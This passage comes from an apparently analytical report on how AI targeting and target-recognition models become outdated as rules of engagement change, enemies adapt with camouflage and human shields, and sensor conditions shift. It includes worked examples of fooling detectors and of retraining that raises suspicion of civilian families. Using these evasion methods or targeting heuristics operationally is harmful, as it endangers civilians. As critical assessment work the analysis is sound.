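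Losing those staff doesn't by itself change how much civilian harm a commander may accept, but other reports suggest that this limit has moved too. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who say that the administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (WBUR, 2026) discusses Hegseth's statement that the US is fighting Iran without "stupid" rules of engagement. Neither report gives a figure for acceptable civilian harm, and no cut-off for the Iran war seems to be public. A speech can still change what officers approve if they take it as a guide to what their superiors want.

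Outside observers find it hard to tell a looser standard from a run of mistakes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026), a former civilian-protection adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs writes that repeated strikes on places where families gather could come from bad intelligence, bad targeting decisions or a higher accepted risk. Someone with access to the target files could start to tell these apart from the civilian-harm estimates made before each strike. If the estimates for approved strikes stayed low while many civilians died, the estimates were wrong. If they rose and the targets were no more valuable than before, commanders were accepting more harm.

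### Israel's limits after 7 October

The Israeli change can be dated more exactly. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack. Israeli procedure had four levels of civilian risk for a strike: none, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. In earlier fighting with Hamas, officers often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, sometimes risked up to five, and rarely risked ten or more. The order made the 20-civilian level standard and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes at that level. It also allowed strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters, who had not been a priority before.

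A second order, late on 8 October, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called this a precaution to limit the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, told the Times that officers might read it as a quota. The military removed the daily limit two days later, which let officers approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful. In November 2023 Israel halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, from 20 to ten. Kingsley describes the new limit as still far more permissive than the rules before the war.

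The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed, but said that the circumstances were unprecedented and that its forces had consistently followed the law. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* took the figure of 20 from the Times, so it is not independent confirmation. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a reported rise from one to 15 civilians for each high-level operative. B., the officer +972 quoted, recalled that the rules were first tightened after about a week.

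All three accounts describe a large loosening of the rules after 7 October, but they differ on the numbers and on when the rules tightened, so an engineer would need the orders themselves to split a training set at each rule change. Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had documented in any comparable period anywhere. That fits a higher limit on civilian deaths, but the count also depends on how many strikes Israel carried out and how large its bombs were.

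The Israeli army treated the same target very differently in 2014 and 2023. When it attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2014, it phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone got out, including him. In October 2023 it dropped a one-ton bomb without warning on the house he was visiting, killing him and, according to his brother, 20 members of his family. His group had joined the attack on Israel three days earlier, so the military value of killing him may have looked higher. A model trained on both cases could learn to account for that change in value only if the files recorded it. Otherwise its training data would contain two similar houses and two different decisions.

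### Where a change leaves a trace

Suppose a staff receives a proposal to strike a money changer at home, with an estimate of four civilian deaths. It refuses in September 2023 and approves a nearly identical proposal in October. The limit on civilian deaths may have risen, the officer handling the file may have gained the authority to approve it, or money changers may have become targets. Kingsley reports that Israel's wider definition of targets did include money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. The archive records only the two decisions, not the reason for the change. That reason matters when the rules change again, because lowering the limit would not take money changers off the target list.

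A change in the numerical limit on civilian harm is usually written into the rules of engagement, but the document is likely to be secret and may cover only one area or target. The assessor needs every dated version and a record of the exceptions, because an exception granted every time in effect raises the limit.

Changes in who may approve a strike also tend to be recorded in written orders. Military Times reports that from late 2015 the Pentagon gave the general running the war against ISIS more authority over strikes that Central Command had previously decided. Even if the order is missing, the names or ranks on the approvals should show the change. Such a change can affect a model even if nobody intends more harm, because a local commander who must act in minutes may approve strikes that a distant headquarters would have sent back with questions.

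The definition of a civilian can change in an official manual or in how analysts fill in a form. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to say that, in cases of doubt, there was no legal presumption that people or objects were civilian. The July 2023 update told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A file on a man with thin evidence either way on whether he is a fighter could therefore have been labelled "approved" in 2017 but call for rejection in 2024. If planners apply the same presumption to bystanders, casualty estimates change too. For a house with one known civilian and four unidentified men, the estimate might have been one civilian death before the update and five after it, even with the same cut-off for acceptable civilian deaths.

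An old version of the manual can also easily stay in use. The inspector general's report of May 2026 cites the December 2016 update. That doesn't mean the Pentagon has withdrawn the 2023 text, but an assessor should ask which edition the labelers used.

Changes in the law itself are the rarest, and the easiest to find because governments publish treaties and statutes. The proportionality rule in the First Additional Protocol dates from 1977, and it did not change when the American civilian-casualty cut-off went from 30 to zero and back up. David Deptula, a retired general who planned US air campaigns, told Defense Daily that the zero standard far exceeded what international law requires. The fact that the law has not changed is therefore very little evidence that a model's labels are still up to date.

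A standard can also move when the limit stays the same but the method of counting changes. Israel has used phone data to estimate how many people are in a building, whereas Kingsley reports that earlier campaigns had commonly relied on surveillance of the building itself. Suppose 20 people lived in a house before the war and the phone data suggest that 75% of the neighbourhood has left. The estimate is then five people, which meets a limit of five. If relatives have moved in and 20 people are living there, a strike that meets the limit on paper could kill four times as many people as the estimate. The written rule would not change, so the assessor also needs dated versions of the estimation method.

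### One thousand proposals under a new limit

Suppose staffs send up 1,000 strike proposals. Officers may approve a strike as routine if the estimated civilian death toll is five or lower, and must otherwise refer it to a higher command. The limit then falls to two.

| Expected civilian deaths | Proposals | Old limit of five | New limit of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 750 | routine | routine |
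| 3 to 5 | 150 | routine | higher command |
| Above 5 | 100 | higher command | higher command |

A model that has copied the old rule perfectly approves 900 proposals. Under the new rule, 150 of those approvals, or one in six, are wrong. The model's inputs are the same as before, so comparing them with earlier inputs would not reveal the change in the rule. If all 150 strikes went ahead and the estimates were right, between 450 and 750 civilians would die in attacks that a higher command should have considered but didn't. The higher command might have approved many of them, as Austin did for Gersten, but it would have had the chance to refuse.

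If the limit instead rises from two to five, a model that copied the old, stricter rule approves 750 proposals, all still permitted. It refers the other 250 upwards, but 150 of those (60%) no longer need referral. Both models match the rule in force 85% of the time.

People are much more likely to notice that a model is applying an old rule when the rules have loosened, because it then refers cases to senior officers needlessly, and after a week of this someone will probably complain that the system is slow. (Whether the model should follow the looser rule is a separate decision.) When the rules tighten, the wrong approvals stay at the lower level and look exactly like correct ones, so they may draw no complaints. It is therefore better to check a sample of recent approvals against the current rule than to wait for complaints.

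The example also assumes that the staffs keep sending the same proposals, which is unlikely to last. Once the limit is two, planners have a reason to choose a smaller bomb or strike at night, so that an estimate of four becomes two. Some may instead report a lower estimate without changing the strike. Suppose 90 of the 150 proposals now arrive with an estimate of two. The old model still approves 900, but only 60 of those approvals, or one in 15, now break the rule, even though nobody has corrected the model. A sudden cluster of estimates at exactly two would also suggest a new limit to an assessor who has no access to the orders, because such clusters rarely appear without one.

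### Telling a new norm from noise

When officers start giving different answers from the model, the standard may have moved, or the officers may just be inconsistent. Suppose the limit has not changed, and an officer gives his own usual answer 85% of the time. A model that predicted his usual answers perfectly would match him on about 850 proposals in 1,000, the same score as the model with the frozen standard, but the disagreements would be different. With a lowered limit, all 150 fall between three and five expected deaths, and in each one the model approves a proposal that should be referred upwards under the rule. An inconsistent officer disagrees with the model in both directions, probably most often in difficult cases.

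In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people reverse themselves on a moral question. Participants saw pairs of invented kidney patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as their number of dependent children and years on the waiting list. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within a period of up to two weeks.

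People changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when almost every fact favoured one patient and less consistent when the facts conflicted. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

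This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable with participants for whom both were stable. With one method that fitted a separate model to each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. With a language model trained on everyone's answers together, it was five points higher. Random answering can explain part of the gap without any change of mind, because it makes a person hard to predict on any day. Better evidence of real change is that the unstable group's errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests.

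Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow a change in people's choices that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness or distraction, but they found the two hard to separate. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were bored. The researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and they call for data on people's reasons.

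The 6% to 20% range is not a reliable estimate for officers. The participants were laypeople answering hypothetical questions, and the study covered days, whereas a targeting archive can span years. Participants always had to give the kidney to one of two patients, so they never faced a decision like refusing a strike. They also had no legal adviser, commander or written limit. Armies often change their standard by order, for everyone on a known date, which should make a new norm easier to recognise than one participant's change of mind about kidneys. A change that spreads through speeches and hints would be closer to the kidney case, since some officers will act on it sooner than others.

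The way the instability arose probably does carry over to targeting decisions. Officers are likely to reverse themselves most on difficult files, including many of those near a limit, where a new norm would also show up first. A few changed answers there are therefore weak evidence of a new norm. Archives that record decisions without reasons have the same gap as the kidney data.

A practical test is to give officers a sample of old files, with the old decisions hidden, and ask them to decide again under today's rules. Let *b* be the number of files approved then and refused now, and *c* the number refused then and approved now. If people are only inconsistent, the two should be roughly equal. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired yes-or-no answers, computes

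(b − c)² / (b + c),

which exceeds about 3.8 by chance only one time in 20. Suppose the officers reconsider 200 files. If 16 go from approved to refused and 14 go the other way, the result is 4/30, or about 0.13, and looks like noise. If 31 become refusals and five become approvals, the result is 676/36, or about 19, which inconsistency would hardly ever produce.

The test goes wrong if the sample contains only approved strikes, which may be all that the archive has. Then *c* must be zero, so every careless refusal counts as a sign of tightening. If officers reverse themselves on one in ten of 200 old approvals, they will refuse about 20 even if the rule hasn't changed. The assessor can allow for this by giving the officers the same files again two weeks later. If they then refuse about one in ten of the strikes they approved the first time, inconsistency alone would produce about 20 refusals.

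Using different officers makes a change in the standard harder to detect, because officers who serve at the same time can disagree widely. It helps to have several people judge each file, including some who made the original decisions. If the answers still shift in one direction, the assessor should look for an order whose date matches the shift. If there isn't one, the officers may be able to explain the change. A note such as "four people upstairs, limit now two" gives the reason for a refusal, but if the file contains only the word "refused", the assessor has to find the officer and ask.

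## Checking whether the enemy has adapted

When an army changes its own limits, someone on its side wrote the order or at least heard it announced. The army has no such record when an enemy changes his habits, and he may have changed them because of the model. Snow also makes a detector worse, but it covers vehicles regardless of how well the detector finds them. An opponent first changes the vehicles the detector is best at finding, and he will probably keep changing them until his losses fall or the effort is more than the vehicles are worth.

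Enemies shift towards behaviour the model handles badly, and the model's average score on randomly held-back cases is a poor guide to this shift. They also tend to start adapting once the system is in use, just after the tests that led to its adoption.

### The bank and the borrower

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) traces the field to work by Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. A common example is a loan applicant who learns what the bank looks at. He may take out another credit card to raise his score, which makes him no more likely to repay.

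The basic game has two moves. The bank sets a rule f, with f(x) = 1 for a record it accepts and −1 for one it refuses. Each applicant then decides whether to change his record from x to some x′, at a cost c(x, x′). In the version in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), he weighs the result against the cost, and his best response is

b(x) = the x′ that gives the highest value of f(x′) − λ · c(x, x′),

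where λ is how heavily the cost counts. Acceptance beats refusal by 2 on this scale, so he changes his record only if that turns a refusal into an acceptance and λ · c comes to less than 2. The bank expects this. It looks for the rule that will be right most often about the records people send in after reacting, P(f(b(X)) = Y), instead of the records as they first stood, P(f(X) = Y). *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) has the same structure.

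Suppose a bank wants borrowers with a true score of at least 600, and applicants can add up to 40 points by shuffling accounts. If the bar is 600, people with a true score of 560 can get in. Raising it to 640 keeps them out, and everyone who deserves a loan can still qualify by shuffling accounts if they need to. But the bank will now refuse an honest applicant with a true score of 620 who doesn't know the trick or can't afford it.

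Fighters try to lower their targeting scores, whereas loan applicants try to raise their credit scores, so an army that anticipates this lowers its threshold. If the system flags scores of 80 and above, and fighters can take 15 points off their scores, the army will flag everyone from 65 upwards. The list then includes every civilian who scores between 65 and 80. This error is more serious than refusing a loan, because a flagged civilian may be killed and a refused borrower can try another bank.

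Keeping the rule secret gives only limited protection. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the observation that people who can't see a classifier still try to get a better result from it. A fighter who never sees the model can still see which cars the drones hit. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones, which has slowed Russian efforts to copy it, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews. But encryption doesn't hide which vehicles the drones destroy.

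The theory also often assumes that an algorithm gets the right answer after each decision, but a targeting system usually gets none for the people it passed over. In the setting of *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020), people arrive one at a time, and the algorithm makes a guess about each one, receives the right answer and can adjust. Even there, each person reacts to the current rule, so the algorithm has no useful data from people who aren't reacting. Once a targeting system is in use, its own strikes affect the behaviour it records, so the only records free of that influence are those from before it was deployed, which are also the oldest.

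People also differ in how easily they can change how they look to the model, which is the subject of *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022). A fighter's organisation may be able to give him a clean phone or lend him another car, while a family in a tent takes whatever phone and lift it can get. After a few rounds of adaptation, the people who still look suspicious may largely be those who lacked the means to change.

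### Stripes, tyres and borrowed families

The best recent example is the paint on Russian lorries behind the front. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. Its makers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). From late May pro-Russian bloggers were posting pictures of lorries painted with zebra stripes. One called the stripes an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). In June the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported a lorry with a swirling black-and-white pattern instead, so the camouflage may already have been changing.

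Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a person sees through the paint easily, but the model must be retrained on thousands of images of painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again." The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) uses the word "brittleness" for the model's reliance on very specific features. The number of lorries the paint has saved is not public. Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence-technology initiative, said only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting.

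In 2023 Russian aircraft appeared with tyres on their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes an exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which US Marines used simple disguises to get past a person detector. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. CSIS reports that both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which confuse human operators as well as software.

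In most of these cases the model misses a real target or leads the army to waste a weapon on a fake one. This hurts the army but puts civilians in little extra danger, because they don't paint zebra stripes on their lorries. Engineers can retrain the model on photographs of striped vehicles without changing the score it gives a farmer's lorry. They still have to keep the target category narrow. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, gave RFE/RL the example of a detector trained on military buses, which nobody would want to extend to school buses.

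The problem is worse when fighters disguise themselves as civilians. In early 2016 BuzzFeed News cited an NBC report that ISIS fighters had started seizing civilian homes and shaving off their beards to avoid American strikes. A former senior US military official also told BuzzFeed News that a fighter who has heard the president promise not to strike when civilians are present will never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back. His account of the incentive is convincing, but he gave no count of such cars, so the remark is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

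A fighter who shaves his beard is harder to identify, which makes distinction harder. If he puts a child in his car, the army may still know exactly who is driving, but the child raises the expected harm, which is a matter of proportionality. A model trained on past approvals would probably have learned to score such a car low because commanders refused to hit it. If fighters exploit that, someone may suggest retraining the model until a child in the car no longer lowers the score. That would be a change of standard, even though it looks like a fix to the model's accuracy, and engineers have no authority to make it. Under the First Additional Protocol, an enemy's use of human shields does not release the attacker from his duties towards those civilians.

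### How fast Ukraine retrains

Ukraine is the best-documented case of an army trying to keep its models current as the enemy adapts. CSIS found Ukrainian companies training small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can update them quickly when Russian methods change. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026) describes a shared set of 5 million labelled frames, mostly from the ministry's Delta combat system, that the ministry continually expands. *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (Neplii, 2026), which relays ministry figures, reports that new material arrives daily. *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, also from the ministry, claims that new data improve detection even of camouflaged tanks.

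Published figures on the speed of adaptation measure different things. Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for aircraft, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and its makers then update every station remotely. Samuel Bendett, an analyst cited by CEPA, another Washington think tank, put the cycle of new drones and new defences against them at two weeks to three months, but that covers jamming and hardware as well as software. There seems to be no public figure for how long it takes to update an image model for a new disguise. Sound may well be the easier case, since changing an engine's noise means rebuilding the engine, while a lorry's appearance can be changed with paint.

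How often the model is out of date depends on how fast the enemy adapts as well as how fast the army responds. Suppose the enemy repaints his lorries every six weeks, and the army needs one week to notice and two to collect images and retrain. The model is then out of date for three weeks in every six. If it finds 80% of the lorries when it is current and 40% when it isn't, it finds 60% on average, but a test in the week after each update will show 80%.

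The ministry said in 2025 that its Avengers system identified about 70% of enemy equipment in video, and it gave the same figure in August 2026. If both figures are right, a year of new data may only have kept the rate steady while the enemy adapted. Alternatively, the ministry may have repeated an old number. It is unclear how the missed targets were counted, and the drone maker mentioned earlier put the rate for automatic targeting at under half.

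### When fighters stop changing phones

Signs in people's behaviour become less reliable in the same way, though nobody can photograph the new behaviour. One such sign, from the Unit 8200 commander's book, is changing phones often. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 people, 200 of them fighters, and a system flags anyone who changes phones often. At first it flags 80% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians. The fighters then learn of the sign, and only 30% still change phones often. Later the fighting drives families from their homes, and 15% of civilians change phones because they have lost the old one or need a network that works.

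| Stage | Fighters flagged (of 200) | Civilians flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adapts | 160 | 196 | 45% |
| Fighters change phones less | 60 | 196 | 23% |
| Displaced civilians change phones more | 60 | 1,470 | 4% |

Before anyone looks at a phone, the odds that a person in the town is a fighter are 200:9,800, or 1:49. Seeing the sign multiplies those odds by the share of fighters who show it divided by the share of civilians who do. That ratio starts at 80/2 = 40, falls to 30/2 = 15 and ends at 30/15 = 2, so the odds for a person who shows the sign fall from 40:49 to 15:49 and then to 2:49. If fighters and civilians changed phones equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the sign would not help tell them apart.

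The length of the list is misleading at both later stages. When the fighters adapt, it shrinks from 356 names to 256, which an optimistic staff could take as a sign that the enemy is losing men. When civilians flee, it grows to 1,530. An officer who still believes that 45% of the names are fighters would conclude that the list includes nearly 690 of them, in a town that has 200. Displacement is strictly a change of battlefield, but in practice it is likely to accompany enemy adaptation, because heavy strikes make fighters careful and drive families out.

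An assessor can check whether a sign the model relies on is fading by looking for it among fighters the army identified without the model, such as prisoners taken in combat. If the model would have flagged 32 of the last 40 prisoners taken before it went into use but only 12 of the latest 40, fighters have probably changed their habits. Fighters who avoid capture may be more careful than prisoners, so the model could flag an even smaller share of all fighters. The assessor should also ask how the enemy might have learned of the sign, such as through a leak, a press report or a run of similar strikes. Comparing the date of that event with the start of the decline helps to tell adaptation from an ordinary change in the population.

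### Learning to suspect families

Retraining brings the model up to date, but it raises a moral problem, because the updated model may treat children in a car as a sign of fighters. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cars on a road carry fighters. At first, children are in five of the fighters' cars and 650 of the 950 civilian ones. A car with children then has a 0.8% chance of carrying fighters (5 in 655), and a car without children has a 13% chance (45 in 345). If the fighters start bringing children in 40 of their 50 cars, the chance rises to 5.8% for a car with children (40 in 690) and falls to 3.2% for a car without (10 in 310).

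A model retrained on the new cases will learn to treat children in a car as a reason for suspicion, and its scores will correctly match the new proportions. But to find four fifths of the fighters again by this sign, the system would have to flag all 690 cars with children, 650 of which belong to ordinary families.

Nobody would knowingly attack a car on a 5.8% chance. The harm comes when the model combines that chance with other signs, because the odds for every family car are now eight times what they were. Suppose that stopping near an ammunition depot multiplies the odds by 16, whoever is in the car. A family that stopped there would have scored 11% before the fighters adapted and now scores 50%, although it has done nothing different. Regaining accuracy on fighters has weakened the protection that distinction is supposed to give this family. A commander who checks only whether the model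 finds as many fighters as it used to will see an improvement.

The alternative is to accept that the model now finds fewer fighters. Engineers can remove the signs that fighters have copied from civilians, or keep the scores of civilian-looking cases at their earlier level. The loan game also suggests preferring signs that are hard for fighters to give up. A fighter can stop changing his phone without weakening his side, but if he stops carrying a weapon or going to firing positions, he has largely stopped fighting. Data on weapons and firing positions is harder to collect at scale, which is partly why armies turned to phone records.

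### Whether an analyst would see it

Human analysts can make the same mistake. Someone who has read three reports of fighters travelling with children will be more suspicious of the next family car, and no retraining log will record when their judgement changed. So the objection to the model can't be that people don't make this mistake.

The evidence favours people over software at seeing through visual disguises, at least those that use paint and tyres, although CSIS also credits software with spotting decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Eyesight doesn't help with patterns in phone records, so any advantage analysts have there would have to come from knowing things the records leave out. For example, an analyst who knows that half the town fled last week has an innocent explanation for 1,470 new phones, but a model can't take this into account unless someone gave it data about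 the displacement. People can also ask why a pattern changed, whereas a model fitted to labels only learns the new proportions.

That advantage disappears if the analyst has no time to use it. In the European policy paper *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) write that people over-rely on automated output and discount evidence against it, especially under stress and time pressure, and that users often can't tell how the system reached its answer. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name won't have time to ask why so many people have new phones. No published experiment seems to have given analysts and models the same task while an opponent adapts, so the claim that people would notice the adaptation sooner is plausible but untested. It is most plausible for analysts who know the area and see cases that the model didn't choose.

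The model is easier to check than an analyst in one respect. After each retraining, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same few thousand people whom investigators have confirmed as civilians. They can compare the results separately for families, displaced people and drivers to see which groups the new version rates as more suspicious. This comparison isn't possible with an analyst, because he can't go back to judging cars as he did before he read the three reports.

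## Checking whether the battlefield still matches the training data

A battlefield can stop matching the training data without anyone trying to deceive the model. The images change when snow covers the vehicles or when an army fits a camera that looks straight down.

The time of year changes how a tank looks in a photograph. At noon in Kyiv in June, the sun is about 63° above the horizon, and a tank 2.5 metres high casts a shadow a little over a metre long. At noon in December, the sun is only about 16° above the horizon and the shadow is almost nine metres long, so it may cover more of the picture than the tank does. A human analyst allows for this without thinking about it, but a model trained on summer footage has had no examples of such long shadows and may rely on short ones to recognise tanks.

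Changes in civilian life also affect the model's inputs. Under a curfew, a baker driving to work at four in the morning may be in the only moving vehicle on the road. When families who have lost their homes sleep in schools, a crowd at a school at midnight is normal, though it would have been very unusual a year earlier.

### Extended operating conditions

Automatic target recognition software finds and names military objects in sensor data. Engineers in the field use "extended operating conditions" to mean test conditions that differ from those in training. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a program which matches new images against measured examples can handle only the situations in its reference database. They were explaining the advantage of programs that predict how a target would look in a new situation. The field later moved towards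 learning from examples, which brought the limitation back.

Much of this work uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud, but the image depends heavily on the viewing angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a small change of angle can change which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. A turned turret, camouflage or a different sensor can also change them.

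The standard data set, MSTAR, dates from the mid-1990s and holds about 14,500 images of ten vehicle types. In the usual test, engineers train on images from a radar looking down at 17° and test on images at 15°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes extended tests that keep the training images at 17° but use test images at 30° or 45°, a different version of the vehicle, or added noise. Radar shadows, like shadows in sunlight, get longer as the angle gets lower. The usual test changes the images little, because the 2.5-metre tank has a shadow of 8.2 metres at 17° and 9.3 metres at 15°. At 45° the shadow is only 2.5 metres.

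Neural networks now score about 99% on the benchmark, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026). A supplier can truthfully quote that figure, but it is a poor guide to how the model will perform on a radar that looks down more steeply than the one used for the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues think results on such benchmarks are close to their ceiling and may not reflect real conditions.

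*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a harder test, with 194,324 radar images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes. Methods that had done well on older data failed when the angle and scene changed. All 40 types are civilian, so the results are only indirect evidence about tanks, but a targeting system also has to recognise civilian vehicles.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* describes a control on the same images, in which the researchers removed the vehicle from each one and had the network name it from what was left. The network was right 63.3% of the time, far more often than it would be by guessing among 40 types. This can happen when the people collecting the images park each type in its own spot, so that the network can identify the type from the ground around it. In another test, the researchers trained the network on simple scenes and tested it on cluttered ones. Removing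 the background then raised accuracy by eight points, so the background had been causing errors. An assessor can ask for the same control on a targeting model. If the model still recognises rocket launchers after they have been erased from the images, it has learned to recognise the places where they stood.

The researchers also varied the training angles while holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, not on the number of training angles. Suppose an air force can collect 3,000 images and expects to look down at angles from 15° to 45°. If it takes 1,000 each at 15°, 30° and 45°, every view is within 7.5° of a training angle. If it takes 500 each at six angles from 15° to 20°, it has twice as many angles, but a 45° view is 25° from the nearest one.

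### Maven outside the desert

Reports from the field are less precise than these tests, but they describe the same problem. Maven's early detectors, trained on drone video from places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, weren't reliable even there. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

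Manson told The Wire China that the detectors' accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the detectors couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. The team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the suppliers retrained their models. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10% and 30%, began to recover, but Manson stressed that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war. Kraus writes that by May, two to three months after the invasion, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently passing Maven's "points of interest" to Ukraine, and once passed 267 in a day. This count doesn't show how many were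 correct.

The percentages need care because an accuracy figure, like Lavender's reported 90%, may count only the objects the system picked. If a road holds 100 tanks and a detector marks 40 objects, 30 of them tanks, it has found 30% of the tanks, and 75% of its marks are right. A journalist could fairly report either number. Comparisons with people are weaker still, since the Maven team had no baseline for human analysts. People on the project also argued to Manson that such comparisons aren't like for like, because software can search far more ground than any analyst and leave a person to check what it finds. That is a fair point about false detections, but it doesn't help with the tanks the software missed, since no one is asked to check places where it found nothing.

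More recent training has focused on ships. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and they have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still below what anyone would want. Some of the boats carry only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking. No accuracy figures for the current Maven in unfamiliar terrain seem to be public, so the academic radar tests are the best measurements available.

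### Why a model stays confident while it fails

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target detector that failed after a change of view. Engineers first gave it data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the detector was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90% confident.

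The 90% was the program's own confidence score, and the article doesn't report what the operators believed. Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times later placed the result in "real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the errors. A commander who trusted the score would have expected 10 errors in every 100 identifications and got 75, and a rule such as "act only above 80% confidence" would not have helped.

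The way many models calculate confidence makes this possible. The model gives each category it knows a raw score, z, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

Suppose a model can classify objects only as missile launchers, lorries or cars, and it gives an unfamiliar object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. The launcher's share of their total is 94%, which the model reports as its confidence. This figure shows only that the launcher fitted best of the three categories. The object could be a water tanker, but the model can't output "none of these" unless engineers have built in that option.

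A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 0.8. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved to new settings, warns that calibration often breaks after the move, and can break differently across classes and regions. Some models become overconfident, while others give low scores to objects they identify correctly. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that radar detectors tend to become overconfident once echoes no longer resemble those in training. An army therefore can't estimate a model's accuracy in a new place by averaging its confidence scores.

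Recalibrating a model's confidence scores doesn't fix its other errors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on a study in which engineers recalibrated an object detector on foggy street scenes. The scores improved, but the detector still located objects less accurately in fog. In a related study, most of the errors a detector made on a new set of road images were missed objects.

Missed detections are easy to overlook because the system shows nothing that scores below its display threshold. If fog cuts a pedestrian's score from 0.8 to 0.4 and the threshold stays at 0.5, the pedestrian disappears from the screen. An analyst checking for bystanders before a strike then sees an empty street, with no low score to warn them.

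### Counting people by their phones in Gaza

The best-documented case of civilian life moving away from a model's assumptions comes from Gaza, where Israel estimated how many people were in a building using a link between phones and people that held before the war. The method was a simple formula, not a learned targeting model fitted to past decisions, but Israel used its estimates in judging proportionality.

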